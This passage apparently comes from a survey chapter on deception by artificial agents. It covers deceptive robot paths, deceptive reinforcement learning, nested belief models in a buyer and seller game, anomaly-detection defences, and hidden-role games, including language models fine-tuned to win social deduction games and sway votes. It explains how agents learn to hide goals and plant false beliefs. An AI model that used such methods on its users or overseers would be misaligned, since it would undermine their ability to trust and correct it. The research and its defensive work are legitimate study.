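The researchers first asked six novices to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen, in 11 layouts. About two thirds of the drawings exaggerated movement towards another goal, 14 per cent switched between goals and 5 per cent were ambiguous. In another 7 per cent, the disc went to the other goal without exaggeration and then turned to the real one.

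In one experiment, 234 online viewers each watched one clip, which stopped at one of three points, and guessed the disc's goal. Exaggerated paths from the program and a novice misled significantly more people than a direct path, as did a professional animator's path that first lined the disc up with the decoy. Viewers identified the goal sooner from the program's smooth path than from the other two misleading paths, and 65 per cent guessed correctly by the last point. The novice had made the disc hover around the decoy, which misled people for longer.

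In a comparison with 313 viewers, exaggerated paths deceived the most people, followed by ambiguous and then switching paths. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were confident that the disc was heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight up the middle.

The method also worked with a physical robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. 120 people watched clips online and guessed which bottle it would reach for. Those who guessed wrong often argued that the arm's first movement would be inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. The partner model assumes that observers make this inference, so the comments support the model more directly than the error rate does.

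### The last point at which a path can deceive

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, studied the same problem on maps. They use a distinction from the theory of military deception between simulation (showing the false) and dissimulation (hiding the real). A path simulates when a decoy seems more probable to the observer than the real goal, as with an exaggerated path, and dissimulates when the observer can't tell which goal is real, as with an ambiguous path.

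A step is truthful if the observer considers the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. If all goals are equally likely at first, every path starts out deceptive. It ends up truthful because the observer finally sees the robot stop at its real goal. The last deceptive point is the step after which the path stays truthful.

A robot could postpone this point forever by walking in circles, so Masters and Sardina measure how much closer the robot has come to its goal by then. They subtract its remaining distance from the shortest distance between start and goal. Extra steps that bring the robot no closer to the goal therefore do not increase the result.

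The geometry of the map limits how far a robot can deceive. Let *a* be the distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the two goals. Let *x* be the distance from the real goal to the point on the shortest route between the goals where both seem equally probable to the observer. Then *x* − *a* = (*c* − *x*) − *b*, so *x* = (*c* + *a* − *b*)/2. With several decoys, the smallest *x* sets the limit.

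For the two doors, *x* is (6 + 5 − 5)/2 = 3 metres, so the tipping point is halfway between them, at (0, 4). No path can deceive this observer once the robot is within 3 metres of the right door. A robot that walks straight ahead to (0, 4) and then turns right covers 7 metres and is ambiguous until it reaches the tipping point. Visiting the left door first would take 11 metres and would not extend the deception past that point.

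Masters and Sardina compared four deceptive strategies with the shortest path on 50 problems on video-game maps. They checked each path at intervals before the limit.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway to the limit | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Visit the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Go directly to the tipping point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
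| Same, but favour routes nearer the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Go to the tipping point and avoid every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last strategy deceived the observer at every check, and its paths were only 15 per cent longer than the shortest path, compared with 74 per cent longer for visiting the decoy. It took about 700 times as long to compute as going directly to the tipping point, because the program worked out the observer's probabilities at each step. On a familiar map, it could calculate them in advance. The shortest paths were also often deceptive, especially early on, because one route can lead towards several goals. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extended deceptive planning to problems other than choosing a path.

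### Keeping several rewards plausible

In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines what the agent is trying to achieve. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gave an agent its real reward function and several false ones. Each function might, for example, reward reaching a different destination. The observer knows all the functions but not which one is real.

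For each candidate, the agent has a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The agent adds up how far each of its past actions fell short of the best action for that candidate, then converts the totals into probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula as before. In a path-planning task with no discounting of later rewards, the total shortfall equals the detour in the door example.

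In Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model, the agent discards actions that make no progress towards its real goal. For each remaining action, it predicts the probabilities the observer would assign to the candidate goals, then chooses the action that gives the highest uncertainty, measured by the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. With the two doors, walking straight ahead gives 1 bit, the maximum, and walking towards the right door gives about 0.4. Swinging wide to the left gives 0.1, so the agent would not choose the exaggerated path that best fools a trusting observer. The agent also drops candidate goals that have become implausible, because trying to keep every goal plausible makes it zigzag.

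The second model, called the irrationality model, balances progress towards the real goal against movement that makes little sense for any goal. Both models hid the goal from a goal-recognition program better than an honest agent did. The irrationality model was more deceptive, but at its stronger setting some of its paths were over four times as long as the honest ones. Even so, the program on average assigned the real goal a slightly higher probability than the best decoy. The agents mostly made the observer less certain and did not create a firm false belief.

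Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model works poorly when the agent must learn its Q-functions by trial and error, without knowing how its environment behaves. ("Model-free" refers only to the environment, since the agent still predicts the observer's beliefs.) The original method trains a separate honest agent for each candidate reward. These agents explore the direct routes to their own goals and learn little about the places in between, where a deceptive agent spends its time.

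Lewis and Miller instead trained the agents together and chose their actions with the deceptive policy from the start. The resulting path costs to the real goal were 1.1 times the optimum, compared with 1.6 times for the earlier model-free method.

Liu and colleagues write that their two methods don't explicitly model an observer, because a designer can't know whether the observer is naive or suspicious. But their ambiguity model calculates probabilities from an observer's perspective, so it does contain a generic partner model. Lewis and Miller defend this approach by arguing that when a move leads equally towards two goals, no recognition method can distinguish between them. That is true only if the observer knows nothing except the robot's movement, because an observer who also knows that the robot usually takes the right-hand door can still guess correctly.

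### When the observer model is wrong

The formula assumes that the observer sees the movement accurately. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods for making a robot's intentions clear assumed an all-seeing observer, whereas people watch from a particular viewpoint. The same problem affects deception, since a wide swing towards a decoy may be obvious from above but hardly visible to someone looking along the direction of the swing.

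People also remember the route. If the robot visits the left door and then turns back, the formula still gives that door the higher probability until the robot reaches the midpoint between the doors, but a person who saw the robot reach the door and leave will rule it out immediately. Masters and Sardina recognise this weakness in visiting the decoy first, a strategy that deceives a goal-recognition program for much longer than it deceives a human.

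An observer may also be wrong about how the robot moves. In the arm experiment, Dragan and colleagues found that a few viewers guessed the right bottle from the beginning because they had false beliefs about the arm's joints. A more accurate model of efficient movement would not have predicted these guesses, because the error was in the viewers' understanding of the robot.

### Observers who expect deception

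The goal-guessing models above assume a trusting observer, who is at level 0 in the earlier numbering. If there are only two goals and the observer expects a decoy, an exaggerated movement towards one goal is strong evidence for the other. When Dragan and colleagues asked participants to deceive with their own arms, one avoided exaggeration because it would make an opponent suspicious.

Liu and colleagues tested 69 people after warning them that the agent might hide its destination. Each saw 38 paths, cut off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the route. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to chance, and they tended to think that even the honest agent was going somewhere else. Suspicion may therefore make observers miss useful information. But every participant received the warning, and people are worse than the program at judging efficient routes, so the experiment can't separate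 the effect of suspicion from that of poor route judgement.

Dragan and colleagues studied repeated deception of the same person by a robot. In each of six rounds, 51 online participants watched half of a disc's path, guessed its goal and then saw the rest. One group saw only exaggerated paths and another only ambiguous ones. For a third group, the researchers treated each round as a game in which the robot lies or tells the truth about its goal and the person trusts or distrusts it. The robot's equilibrium strategy is to lie at random half the time. The disc lied in the first round, when nobody expected it, and then followed this strategy.

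In the first round, the exaggerated path deceived everyone, while the ambiguous path deceived about 40 per cent of people. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive than the exaggerated one. The mixed strategy produced the most wrong guesses over the six rounds because people kept trusting a robot that was sometimes honest.

Part of that lead may be luck. The disc's path was misleading in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so a person who always trusted it would have been wrong in four of the six rounds. If the path had been misleading in only three rounds, that person would have been wrong half the time, about as often as with the ambiguous path. Dragan and colleagues expect the two strategies to become equally effective over many more rounds.

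The partner model still helps the robot make each movement convincing. After the first round, however, the robot decides at random whether to lie, and it would do so in the same way against any opponent.

### Effects on trust

Being deceived also changes how people regard the robot. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) reviewed 16 experiments on deception in human-robot interaction (HRI), drawn from a search of the literature up to early 2024. The experiments had 2,663 participants in total, 1,565 of them in a single study. The reviewers did not combine the results statistically because the experiments measured very different things.

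Three of the experiments, by Dragan and colleagues, de Oliveira and colleagues (2021) and Ayub and colleagues (2021), used deceptive paths. According to the review, these paths made the interaction more engaging or amusing, but trust fell in the two experiments that measured it. Ayub and colleagues also found, in a study of 60 participants, that paths whose deception adjusts during the movement fooled people better over repeated encounters than fixed ones.

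Dragan and colleagues provide weak evidence that deception increases engagement. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle a robot arm would take and grab it first. After the arm deceived them, they rated it as a better adversary and trusted it less. They also rated engagement higher, but this increase was no longer significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once. The increase in perceived intelligence was not significant even before the correction, although the article's discussion lists it as significant.

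Seven of the twelve thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two believed a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) proposed an experiment on cues that unintentionally reveal a robot's deception. Students would play a problem-solving game with a robot, and the researchers would measure how such cues affect the students' trust and whether they see the robot's behaviour as intentional.

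## Planning through another agent's reasoning: nested models of buyer and seller

Dragan and colleagues' disc coped with suspicious viewers by lying at random. An agent can also plan around suspicion by using a nested model, which includes the partner's beliefs about the agent. A simulated shop, in which a seller watches a buyer before setting prices, is simple enough to show how much each extra layer of modelling helps.

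### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that makes a series of choices without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible state. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

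Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper first published in 2005, extended this to several agents. In their interactive POMDP, the unknown state includes a model of the other agent as well as the physical surroundings. The model covers the other agent's preferences and its beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. If θ stands for one possible type of partner and *a* for an action it has just taken, the agent updates its belief like this:

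P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ)

To find P(*a* | θ), the probability that a partner of type θ takes action *a*, the agent has to solve that partner's planning problem. If the partner also models others, it has to solve their planning problems too. The nesting ends at level −1, with an agent that models nobody.

The agent also uses the model to look ahead. For each action it might take, it computes the belief its partner would form, the partner's best reply and the reward the agent would then receive. It can therefore find that a misleading action would earn it a higher reward.

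Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi present their framework as a complement to the more traditional Nash equilibrium approach. They allow beliefs to be nested without limit, but a program can then only approach the optimal plan, so practical versions stop at a fixed level.

### The buyer and the seller

Alon and colleagues used this framework for their 2023 buyer and seller task. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and knows the distance to each fruit, but not how much the buyer likes each one. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer must buy one.

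The buyer's total payoff is the value of the first fruit minus the distance walked, plus the value of the second fruit minus its price. The seller earns the price of the fruit it sells. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A buyer that considers only the current stage therefore walks to the apple in the first stage if its value exceeds its distance, and buys the apple in the second if its value exceeds its price.

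The agents differ only in how they model each other:

- The naive buyer, at level −1, makes each choice separately and ignores the seller.
- The inferring seller, at level 0, assumes a naive buyer and works backwards from the first choice to the buyer's preferences. It starts by treating all values from 0 to 10 as equally likely.
- The deceiving buyer, at level 1, predicts the prices that the inferring seller would set after each possible first choice.
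- The sceptical seller, at level 2, assumes that it faces a deceiving buyer.
- The buyer at level 3 plans around the sceptical seller.

The simulated buyers choose with random noise, so they usually take the better option. The calculations below leave out this noise.

### A buyer that wants the orange

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, and the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. The naive buyer would lose 0.5 on the apple and gain 0.5 on the orange, so it walks to the orange. The seller concludes that the orange is worth between 9 and 10 to this buyer.

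Under the paper's pricing rule, the seller picks the price that maximises expected revenue, which is the price times the probability of a sale. A price of 9 guarantees a sale. At 9.5 the probability is only one half, so expected revenue is 4.75. The seller therefore charges 9, or slightly less when choices are noisy. The buyer gains another 0.5 and ends with 1.0.

The deceiving buyer walks to the apple and loses 0.5. The seller now concludes that the apple is worth between 1 and 10. An apple priced at *m* would sell with probability (10 − *m*)/9, so the expected revenue is *m*(10 − *m*)/9, which is highest at *m* = 5. The orange then also costs 5. The buyer buys the orange, gains 4.5 and ends with 4.0.

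The price of 5 depends a little on how one applies the rule. The rule counts revenue only from the fruit being priced. Starting from the orange instead of the apple gives an orange price of 4.5, and counting revenue from both fruits gives 4.75, so the buyer's total is between 4.0 and 4.5.

Most of this gain comes from hiding information. A seller that had not seen the first choice would still consider all values equally likely and would charge 5 for each fruit. Walking to the apple lowers the orange's price from 9 to about what it would be if the buyer had chosen in private. This saves 4, but taking the unwanted fruit loses 1, leaving a gain of 3. The seller also forms a false belief, since it rules out the apple's true value of 0.5 and reduces its average estimate for the orange from 5 to 4.5. This error lowers the price by at most 0.5. If the buyer could choose in private, it would take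 the orange first and end with 5.0, more than it gets through deception.

The trick works because nine out of ten naive buyers would take the apple at these distances. Only buyers who value the orange above 9 have a reason to hide their preference. A buyer following the fixed rule "take the very near fruit" would do just as well here without a partner model. The model lets the buyer discover that rule and change it if the seller starts to set prices differently.

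### Scepticism and the next level

The sceptical seller knows that a deceiving buyer will take an apple 1 step away whatever its preferences, so it learns nothing from this choice and sets both prices at 5. Its belief is now correct, but the seller can't recover the information that the buyer has hidden, and the buyer still ends with 4.0.

The level-3 buyer also takes the apple. Deceiving buyers so rarely walk to the distant orange that the sceptical seller would treat that choice as a sign of a very strong preference and raise the price. Alon and colleagues describe this buyer as cornered, because it has to behave much like the level-1 buyer and can deceive the seller only in small ways, mainly when the fruits are about equally far away.

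A seller gains more from scepticism when the buyer walks to the distant fruit. Suppose the apple is 7 steps away and the orange 3. The naive buyer takes the apple if it is worth more than 7, and the inferring seller then charges 7 for it. If the apple is worth *r* > 7, taking it first gives the buyer 2(*r* − 7) in total. Taking the orange first gives (7 − *r*) + (*r* − 5) = 2, because the seller then charges only 5 for the apple. The deceiving buyer therefore takes the apple first only if it is worth more than 8. In the noisy simulations, the buyer switches to taking the apple first when it is worth about 7.5.

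The sceptical seller allows for this and charges 8 after seeing the buyer take the apple. The level-3 buyer therefore takes the apple only if it is worth more than 8.5. The same calculation gives a threshold of 8.75 for a level-5 buyer, and the threshold approaches 9 at higher levels, with each increase half the size of the one before. At 9, neither side would gain by changing its strategy under this pricing rule.

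The buyer's gains shrink as planning gets deeper. If all preferences are equally common, deceiving the inferring seller raises the buyer's average total by 0.1 over naive play. Against the sceptical seller, level-3 planning adds only 0.025 over level-1 play. Alon and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of deeper planning level off in settings like theirs.

### Measuring concealment, credence and error

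Alon and colleagues use information theory to measure three aspects of this contest. The first is concealment, which they measure with the mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice. This is how much the choice reveals about the preferences on average, in bits. With the apple 1 step away and no noise, a naive buyer's choice reveals 0.47 bits. With the fruits at equal distances, it reveals 1 bit. When the apple is 1 step away, the deceiving buyer always takes it, so its choice reveals nothing.

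The other two measures use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which indicates how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

The researchers measure credence, or how much the seller trusts the signal, by comparing the seller's beliefs before and after the buyer's choice. The less those beliefs change, the more sceptical the seller is. To measure error, the researchers compare the buyer's real policy with the policy the seller attributes to it.

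| Noise-free case, apple 1 step away | Naive buyer, inferring seller | Deceiving buyer, inferring seller | Deceiving buyer, sceptical seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information revealed by the first choice, on average | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Change in the seller's belief when the orange is worth 9.5 | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |
| Price of the orange | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer's total | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

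Alon and colleagues treat the error measure as an indicator of how effective the deception is, as distinct from mere hiding, but it doesn't measure how much the buyer gains. In the noise-free example, the error for this buyer is infinite because the inferring seller thinks a buyer with these preferences would never take the apple, yet the mistake changes the price by at most 0.5. The error measure is a divergence between policies, while the effect on the price also depends on how the seller uses its beliefs.

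### Deception without a reward for deceiving

In earlier work, Strouse and colleagues (2018) gave competing agents extra reward for reducing the mutual information between their actions and their intentions. The reward for Alon and colleagues' buyer depends only on fruit, distance and price, with no bonus for hiding its intentions or causing a false belief, and the buyer doesn't use the information measures to plan. It deceives because its model of its partner predicts that a misleading choice will lower the price.

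Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind alone doesn't produce this behaviour. The two agents' interests must also conflict, as in Wagner and Arkin's test for when deception can benefit the deceiver. If their interests matched, the buyer could use the same nested model to make its preferences clearer.

Alon and colleagues gave the buyer an accurate model of the seller, including its starting beliefs and pricing rule. The simulations therefore show that deception can follow from an accurate partner model and a conflict of interest, but not that an agent would acquire such a model on its own. They also leave open how closely people would follow this pattern.

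### The computing cost of depth

If an agent considers |*M*| possible models of its partner, an agent at level *k* must solve |*M*|^*k* planning problems. With three models, that is 3 problems at level 1, 9 at level 2 and 27 at level 3. Each problem can itself be hard. Alon and colleagues cite a result that planning of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Earlier theoretical studies mostly stopped at level 2 in this numbering.

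The shop avoids much of this difficulty because it has only two fruits and one strategic choice. A buyer that visited a hundred shops whose sellers remembered earlier visits would need far more computation, even at level 1.

### When a deep thinker meets a simple partner

Strictly nested models assume that an agent's partner reasons exactly one level below it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when that assumption fails, using a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything.

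The simplest senders are either random or threshold senders. A random sender makes random offers and ignores the replies. A threshold sender starts by offering nothing and raises its offer after each rejection, up to a limit. The level-0 receiver usually identifies the sender from its first offer. It accepts any tolerable offer from a random sender, because rejecting it would not improve later offers, but it rejects a threshold sender's offers until they improve.

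A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. Because choice noise is low in these simulations, a threshold sender is about 22,000 times less likely to open with 0.1 than with nothing, so one small offer convinces the receiver that the sender is random. The sender then makes the lowest offer the receiver will accept, round after round. The receiver doesn't become suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to produce a series of identical low offers as any other particular series.

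A level-2 receiver recognises this pretence and responds with its own. If it would accept very little, it pretends to be more demanding by rejecting low offers, which leads some senders to offer more. When the levels match in this way, the agent that reasons more deeply benefits.

The level-2 receiver misjudges simpler partners. It takes 5 rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with 2 for the level-0 receiver, because it suspects that the sender is only pretending to be random. It also mistakes threshold senders for random ones, because their low opening offers don't fit its model of a level-1 sender, and so it accepts most of what they offer. A threshold sender improves its offers only after a rejection, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake.

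The researchers relate their results to paranoia, but this second mistake is closer to helplessness than to suspicion. The receiver loses money because it thinks its partner can't be influenced. The simulations show how too much depth can create lasting false beliefs. A link to paranoia in people is still a hypothesis, which the researchers propose to test by having people with and without persecutory delusions play against simulated partners of different depths.

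They also suggest two ways to make the receiver less rigid by removing the assumption that causes the problem. It could consider partners at every lower level at once, which would take more computation, or it could reduce its own depth of reasoning after learning that a partner isn't trying to deceive it.

### Defending against a deeper partner

A receiver can't represent a sender that reasons more deeply than it does. If a level-0 receiver faces a level-1 sender, no amount of Bayesian updating will lead it to the right explanation of the sender's behaviour. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for such a receiver. The receiver only has to notice that none of its partner models fits what is happening, even if it can't understand the deception.

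The defence makes two checks after each round. First, it simulates many series of offers for every type of partner it can model and compresses each with gzip, a common file-compression program. It then compresses the real series for comparison. Repetitive data compress well, so a sender that claims to be random but keeps making the same offer will stand out. Second, it compares the mark's total earnings with what the mark would expect to earn from each type of partner.

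The mark rules out any type that fails either check for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, it stops using its partner model and switches to a defensive policy, which in the ultimatum game means rejecting every further offer. This hurts both sides, but the threat can deter a level-1 sender, which can simulate the defence and predict when it will be triggered.

Without the defence, the deceptive senders kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected. With one setting of the defence, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and be more generous to avoid detection.

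A smaller gap doesn't always mean a higher reward for the receiver. Some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with the undefended game, because the players stopped trading sooner. Strict settings also raised false alarms against truly random senders, which couldn't respond to the threat, so the receiver gave up money it could have had. No single setting worked best against all the senders, and the researchers chose the settings by hand.

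The defence can also protect a deceiver. The researchers tested it in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The computer picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
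| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 is in use. A naive row player who knows this chooses the top row, which has the higher average payoff. A level-0 column player infers the right table and chooses the middle column, so both get 0. A level-1 row player deceives the column player by choosing the bottom row, as if table 2 were in use. The column player then moves to the left column, and the row player gains 4.

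A level-2 column player recognises this trick and chooses the right-hand column, so the deceiver loses 2 each round. The deceiver can't model such an opponent and attributes its choices to noise. With the anomaly check, the deceiver detects that the choices don't fit a level-0 player. It still can't explain how it was outmatched, but it switches to the row with the best worst-case payoff. In table 1 this is the top row, the honest choice, and both players get 0 again.

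### How much depth helps

In 2013, de Weerd and colleagues had already reported diminishing returns from extra levels of reasoning in simulated competitive games. In the buyer and seller task, one reason is that the first deception removes most of the information in the signal, leaving little for the next level to exploit.

Deeper theory of mind can matter more when populations of agents adapt to each other. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, Sarkadi (2023) simulated societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception. Investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. Any advantage lasted only until the other side caught up, so the leading strategies kept changing in a cycle. Greater depth affected deceivers and investigators differently, and the outcome also depended on population size and on whether agents learned from each other.

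However, evolution need not favour deep reasoning. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) analyses a model in which agents with higher cognitive levels can deceive those with lower ones. Deceivers have a great deal of power in this model because they know whether their deception has worked before they act. Even so, in almost all games, everyone in a stable state has the lowest cognitive level and plays the same efficient actions. This is consistent with Sarkadi's simulations, where the population keeps cycling and so isn't in a stable state.

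Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of mind: Did evolution fool us?*, also used evolutionary game theory to ask why people reason to only a limited depth. They found that limited depth can be best in evolutionary terms even if deeper reasoning uses no extra biological resources. The computation required, described above, is therefore only one possible reason for agents to stop early.

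Experiments suggest that people do stop after a few levels. Alon and colleagues' buyer and seller paper cites an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (Top, de Weerd and colleagues, 2025) studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 24 actions arranged in a circle. A player scores by choosing the action one step ahead of the other player's. Before each round, one player announced an action but could then choose another. Honest cooperation was faster and earned more points, but players mostly lied. They usually used no more than second-order theory of mind.

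Newer work studies the targets of deception. *AVCORP* (2026) combines theory of mind with communication theory to identify and resist deception. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* compares agents that tell the truth with agents that investigate, and relates their effectiveness to how the agents are connected. In such a network, a defender's effectiveness depends on its position as well as on the depth of its partner model.

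## Learners rewarded for misleading others about their role

Planning through nested models, as Alon and colleagues' buyer did, would take far too much computation in a game with six players moving around a map. Aitchison and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning and gave each agent a bonus during training for misleading other players about its role. They call this method Bayesian belief manipulation.

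### Rescue the General

The researchers designed a hidden-role game, Rescue the General, with one red player, one green player and four blue players. Blue's goal is to find a general and move them to the edge of the map, red's is to kill the general, and green's is to harvest trees. Players know their own role but nobody else's, and see only the part of the map around them.

Two players have to work together to move the general, one tile at a time. A blue player that finds the general therefore needs help from someone who might be red. Players can also shoot, and they can call a vote near a dead body or a vote button, as Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) explain in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, a later paper that uses the same game.

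| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| General rescued | −10 | 0 | whatever brings blue's total to 10 |
| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue reaches the general for the first time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| General moves closer to the edge | 0 | 0 | 1/20 of what blue still needs to reach 10 |

Blue earns points for partial progress because a rescue is too complicated to learn from the final result alone. Red earns 5 points if time runs out, so it can score just by delaying blue. Green can earn 10 points by harvesting every tree, but this doesn't end the game.

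### Predicting what an action gives away

A player who sees another player act can estimate how likely each role would be to take that action. The estimate depends on what the observer thinks the other player can see. For example, walking away from the general looks suspicious only if the observer thinks the player has noticed the general.

The partner model therefore has to be second-order, representing what the other players believe about the agent. For each other player, a module estimates what that player would expect the agent to do in each possible role. Aitchison and colleagues call these estimates inverse predictions. The model also tracks the probability that each player assigns to the agent having each role.

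Such a module is easier to train in a simulation because the program has access to every player's view. Sane and colleagues train theirs to predict what another player observes, using that player's actual observations as the correct answers.

### From Bayes' rule to a bonus

Let *b*(*z*) be the probability that an observer gives to role *z*, and let π(*a* | *z*) be the probability with which the observer expects that role to take action *a*. If the agent's true role is *r*, a Bayesian observer who sees the action will change its probability for *r* to

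*b*′(*r*) = π(*a* | *r*) *b*(*r*) / Σ π(*a* | *z*) *b*(*z*)

where the sum covers all roles. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the Bayes factor:

ρ = *b*′(*r*) / *b*(*r*) = π(*a* | *r*) / Σ π(*a* | *z*) *b*(*z*)

The factor ρ is above 1 if the action makes the true role more probable to the observer and below 1 if it makes that role less probable. The bonus is −ln ρ, which is negative for revealing actions and positive for misleading ones.

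A blue player knows that the other five are one red, one green and three blue, so before seeing anything it gives each of them a 1/5 chance of being red, 1/5 of being green and 3/5 of being blue. The table shows what red would earn for two possible actions.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability if red | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Expected probability if green | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected probability if blue | 0.1 | 0.2 |
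| Average over the roles | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Bayes factor for red | 3 | 0.42 |
| Bonus | −1.10 | 0.88 |
| Observer's new probability for red | 0.60 | 0.08 |

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, red's total bonus over a game depends only on the probability the observer assigns to red at the beginning and at the end. For example, if red takes action A and then action B, that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and falls back to 0.35. The bonuses are −1.10 and 0.53, which total −0.57, or about ln(0.2/0.35). Taking the actions in the opposite order gives the same total. Red therefore gains nothing from a false signal if it gives itself away afterwards.

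### Did the bonus mislead blue?

Aitchison and colleagues compared four training runs in which red earned the bonus with four in which it didn't. Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it. Red's average score was −7.21 with the bonus and −8.71 without it. If no game ran out of time, these scores imply that red won about 14 per cent of games with the bonus and 6 per cent without it.

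The researchers also calculated what a blue player would score if it knew only the number of players in each role. This baseline is 0.659, so blue seemed to do worse after watching red than it would have without observing anything. That would be a stronger result than successful hiding, because a red player that reveals nothing leaves blue at the baseline, and blue can fall below it only by forming false beliefs.

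However, the confidence intervals are wide, and four runs per group are too few to establish that 0.617 is below 0.659. The baseline is also questionable. It matches the score of a blue player that knows its own role and gives each of the other five players a 0.2 probability of being red. The geometric mean of the probabilities this player gives to the truth is (1 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2)^(1/6) = 0.659. But this player only distinguishes red from not red. If it has to guess among all three roles, the same calculation gives (1 × 0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/6) = 0.45. If blue's predictions covered all three roles, 0.45 is the proper comparison, and blue learned something useful from its observations in both groups.

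Because the researchers discard the module after training, the finished red player can't adjust without retraining if blue starts to interpret actions differently. Whether a policy without its module still deceives intentionally depends on how one defines intent.

### Agents that earned no bonus

Aitchison and colleagues also looked for deception in agents that earned no bonus for deceiving. Green learned to deceive even though it is neutral in the fight over the general, while Red, which has the most obvious reason to hide its role, did not.

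One possible explanation is that green's rewards are easier to learn from. Green earns a point for every tree, and a blue player that mistakes it for red may shoot it and end the harvest. Red gets a single result at the end of the game, which depends on all six players' actions. Aitchison and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this explanation, but work on language models gives it some support.

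In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in each of six games and kept the other players fixed. The trained player took different roles, and its only reward was 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only about 0.25 across training. The best overall result, about 0.63, was in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave a clearer public record.

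More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a small language model for identifying each player's team from Avalon transcripts, its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.78. Models could also learn to influence votes if the reward measured that influence directly, but these gains depended more on the exact reward and setting. The results are not final, since the paper calls one of its training curves a placeholder for an unfinished run.

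### Hiding a goal without modelling the observer

An agent can also learn to conceal its intentions without a partner model. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, who knows which of two goals has a reward. A second agent, Bob, will later have to infer the goal by watching her. Alice trains alone, but she knows whether Bob will be a friend or a rival.

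The method compares Alice's policy for the current goal with her average policy over all goals, which is what someone who didn't know the goal would expect from her. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two measures how much her actions in a given situation reveal about the goal. If Bob is a rival, the method multiplies this amount by a weight, which sets how much reward Alice will give up for secrecy, and subtracts the result from her reward. If Bob is a friend, it adds the result instead.

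They first tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the top two corners. When Alice learned to hide her goal, she walked straight up until she had to turn. This is the ambiguous path from the experiments on robot motion, and here it added no steps to her route. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when Alice learned to hide it than when she learned to reveal it. The researchers trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported only the best Bob's results, so the difference isn't due to a poorly trained Bob.

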